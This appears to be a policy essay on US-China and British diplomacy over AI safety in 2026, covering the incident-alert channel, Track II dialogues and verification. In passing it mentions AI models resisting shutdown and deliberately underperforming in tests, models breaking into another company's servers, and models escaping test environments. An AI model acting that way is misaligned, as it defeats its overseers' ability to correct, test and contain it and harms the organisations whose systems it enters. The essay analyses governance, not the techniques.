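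Trade officials ran the September talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and that chip export controls were kept off the agenda. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

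On September 26, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts considered the new working groups important. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still used the term "artificial intelligence".

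Bessent gave more detail in a speech on November 10, covered in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

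Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together. The next day Bessent said that the two had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons but weakens its wording, because an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved" without having much control.

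American voters seem to have had little influence on these steps. Their worry had been steady since 2023, while the talks stopped in 2024 and resumed in 2026. The first concrete result was a channel for reporting incidents, probably because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. The break-in can't have prompted the dialogue itself, which the leaders had agreed to two months earlier.

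In a post on September 14, ten days before the summit, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and blamed China for Americans' opposition to AI and data centers. The administration therefore did not present the talks as an answer to public worry. On the Chinese side, Xi made the decisions and the foreign and commerce ministries announced them.

### The British proposal

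Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the plan in September as a pitch for Britain to act as an honest broker. Burnham also argued that month that governments should take the biggest decisions about AI instead of leaving them to technology companies (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

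The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on November 30, sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

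Britain's AI Security Institute will propose international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting this effort ahead of a domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This is risky because the G20 works by consensus and Trump rejected global rules 11 days before Burnham's announcement.

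The British case is the clearest evidence of whose advice reached a Western leader. A statement from Prime Minister Burnham's office credits conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and cites no polls. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders told Burnham in a letter dated November 29 that nobody knows how to make sure an AI model always behaves as its developers intend.

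The letter can't have been the source of the plan, since Burnham had announced the plan two months earlier, when rogue AI agents were prominent in the news. Politicians seldom admit to following polls, so their silence about public opinion proves little. The fourth guardrail suggests that Burnham was at least thinking about voters.

### Scientists and scholars who kept talking

While official talks were suspended, Chinese and American specialists continued to meet in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks on matters their governments also discuss. Participants can include think tank researchers, academics and retired military officers. The longest-running series on AI and security brings together Tsinghua's center and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Xiao and colleagues count 14 rounds since October 2019. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped start a second series,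 for senior scientists.

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, says the discussions range from loss of control to AI-assisted cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Participants also work on confidence-building measures, small steps that make each side's behavior easier to predict. The Tsinghua and Brookings teams have each published three reports on AI terms, which help because "loss of control" has no established definition in Chinese.

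Ideas from these meetings can reach governments through the people who attend and through publications. Xue Lan, Yao and Yi Zeng help run China's AI safety association, and in 2019 Xue became chair of a government expert committee on AI governance. Before Trump's visit to Beijing, Xiao recommended better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. By November both were part of the official dialogue. Sun proposed extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and Bessent later announced something even broader.

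The match is only weak evidence of influence. American officials proposed the incident channel, and hotlines were a familiar tool of arms control long before AI. The Hugging Face break-in also gave negotiators a reason to want such a channel without a think tank's suggestion.

The dialogues can also make the two countries seem to agree more than they do. Xiao reports from personal experience that many experts on both sides have similar concerns. But people who doubt that AI is dangerous, or that the other side is worth talking to, have little reason to attend, so the participants are self-selected, like the members of an opt-in panel.

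A small circle of scientists and scholars accounts for most of China's unofficial participation. They probably supplied options and vocabulary for the official talks, but they did not decide whether to hold them. The officials who negotiated in September worked on tariffs, and nobody knows how many of them share Yao's fears.

### Singer and Palmer on what is possible

Just before the Washington summit, Scott Singer, who works on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, argued for limited cooperation in a *Foreign Policy* article, *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer 2026). He recommends starting with narrow measures to prevent extreme risks, manage crises and develop verification tools. His position falls between two American camps. One wants a full treaty, though the two governments can't yet agree on which AI risks are most serious. The other thinks dialogue is pointless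 unless China is desperate.

Each measure would be useful to both countries even if they remained rivals, so the argument doesn't depend on trust. A model that helps terrorists make a pathogen is dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. Governments have avoided technical exchanges for fear of helping a competitor, so Singer suggests comparing general approaches without sharing the details. Experts could discuss how to test more models for more threats, or how to keep a model from leaving its test environment, without revealing the methods they use to provoke unsafe behavior. American experts could also explain how they decided who should get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Each small agreement would make a larger one easier.

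Palmer (2026), in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety*, a column published a week later, gave two reasons to expect little cooperation. First, the two sides understand AI risk differently. America's technology elite worries about superintelligence, while Chinese bureaucrats, who work in a tradition influenced by cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and societies), worry about technical failures, unemployment and politics. Second, the two governments have different powers. Chinese leaders can change rules almost at will, whereas American companies can lobby or sue, and Congress is too divided to pass much. Chinese leaders might therefore mistake Washington's inability to keep a promise for dishonesty.

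Palmer's first reason compares different kinds of people. Comparing American company leaders with Yao and Zeng, or Trump's officials with Chinese ones, removes much of the contrast, since Trump shows no more fear of superintelligence than a Chinese bureaucrat does. Chinese bureaucrats also write about runaway AI. According to MIRI, China's newest safety framework, from its main AI standards body, covers reports of models that resist shutdown and deliberately underperform in tests.

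The second reason is stronger. The White House accord that Trump signed with AI companies that month is voluntary, so he could not honestly promise Beijing that the companies would follow a particular rule.

Events have partly supported each writer. Eleven days after Palmer's column, the governments announced the incident channel, and Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices closely resembles Singer's first proposal. In Shenzhen, however, Trump rejected global rules, as Palmer would have predicted. Palmer accepts that the countries share some problems, and Singer does not expect a treaty soon, so they mainly disagree about whether small steps lead to bigger ones. The 2024 talks led to no further steps for two years. The 2026 talks are too recent to judge, and the first useful evidence will be whether either government sends an alert that embarrasses one of its own companies.

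### Suspicion on both sides

Some Chinese commentators see Western warnings about AI as a tactic. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that China dismissed a week of alarm in Silicon Valley as "fearmongering". Security minister Chen Yixin's article from about the same time did not mention human extinction. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators say that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference in July. They also predict that the United States will keep tightening its controls on Chinese AI.

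That prediction has come true at least for chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on relations after the Shenzhen meeting. Trump also gave the commentators some support in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States wants safety rules to bind other countries but not itself.

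Some Chinese commentators' suspicion that Americans spread fear of AI to slow China down does not explain the warnings themselves. Western scientists direct most of them at American companies, Burnham's guardrails would bind those companies first, and Yao and Zeng give much the same warnings in China. Trump, who also finds the warnings inconvenient, accuses China of spreading fear to slow America down. The two accusations can't both be right, and each gives a leader an excuse to ignore worried people at home.

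The governments also disagree about where to negotiate. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, China's foreign ministry supported the idea of an AI institution under the United Nations, where developing countries hold most of the votes. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang again favored the United Nations at Davos in January 2025, in a speech warning against "reckless competition". Such statements are signs that China is willing to coordinate, as MIRI presents them, but they are also bids for a forum in which China would have more support than the United States.

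### Starting from the risks that both elites name

Negotiators can start with the specific risks that influential people on both sides have already named, without first settling how dangerous AI is overall.

| Risk | Named on the Chinese side | Named on the American or British side |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Chen, Yao, Zhang | Singer, Burnham |
| Misuse of biology | Xiao | Singer |
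| AI escaping human control | Xi, the standards body | Burnham, the AI Security Institute |
| Mistaking an AI failure for an attack | Xiao | Bessent |
| Machines making military decisions | Xi | Biden, Trump (according to Bessent) |

Extinction does not appear in the table and does not need to, because measures that keep AI systems under control would reduce that risk even if one side considered it science fiction.

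Job losses are the AI risk that most consistently worries ordinary people in both countries, yet neither government has made them part of the announced dialogue. Sun suggests unemployment as a subject for joint discussion. Discussing it would not directly make frontier AI safer, but it would give citizens a reason to care whether the talks continued.

### Surviving a change of leader or of line

The principle of human control over nuclear weapons survived the change from Biden to Trump, but the dialogue on AI did not resume for more than a year and a half. Meetings are harder to sustain than principles because they need officials who want to hold them, and new leaders often replace those officials. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable.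 A more durable AI channel would mean permanent staff, regular test messages and a written list of events that trigger an alert.

The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, and in September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. A tariff dispute could therefore end the AI talks even if neither side objected to them.

The wording of an agreement also matters because official terms change. Chinese official language on loss of control has changed a good deal since 2023 and could change back, and Washington has renamed the whole technology. If an agreement required each side to report "loss of control", its meaning would depend on who was defining the phrase at the time. A requirement to report any case in which a model enters another organization's computers without permission would keep the same meaning even if either government's official position changed.

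Palmer's point about unequal powers also suggests that each government should promise only what it can deliver itself. An American president can order officials to send an alert or share testing methods without asking Congress. To address the Chinese suspicion that safety rules are a trap, any limit would also have to apply to American companies from the first day.

### Verification when nobody can see what the other side believes

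Governments often judge whether a promise will hold by asking whether the other side is sincere. Evidence of sincerity is weak here, because no poll of China's leaders exists and American polls have been poor predictors of what the US government does.

Inspections make sincerity less important. Suppose that a government gains *G* by secretly breaking a limit without being caught and loses *L* if the other side catches it, and that *d* is the chance of being caught. Breaking the limit pays on average only if (1 − *d*) × *G* is greater than *d* × *L*. The government therefore has reason to comply whenever

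d > G / (G + L)

If the penalty for getting caught is four times the gain from cheating, a detection rate above 20% is enough to deter it. If a secret lead in AI is worth four times the penalty, the rate has to exceed 80%. A government that really fears AI gains less from cheating, so its *G* is smaller, but a partner who can't observe that fear has to plan for the larger value. With no inspections, the detection rate *d* is close to zero, and only a government's sincerity keeps it from cheating.

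Tools for checking whether a model is safe barely exist. Singer notes that neither country can do this confidently, and Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham much the same about future, more capable systems. An agreement that models must be "safe" could not currently be checked, however much both publics wanted it.

The incident channel avoids part of this problem. When a model from one country breaks into a company in the other, the victim can see the damage, and a government that stays silent risks exposure. The channel is much weaker for accidents inside a laboratory, which the other side may never learn about. In the United States, employees and journalists have revealed some of these accidents. China has fewer people who could safely do so, so an agreement that relied on leaks would expose American breaches more often than Chinese ones.
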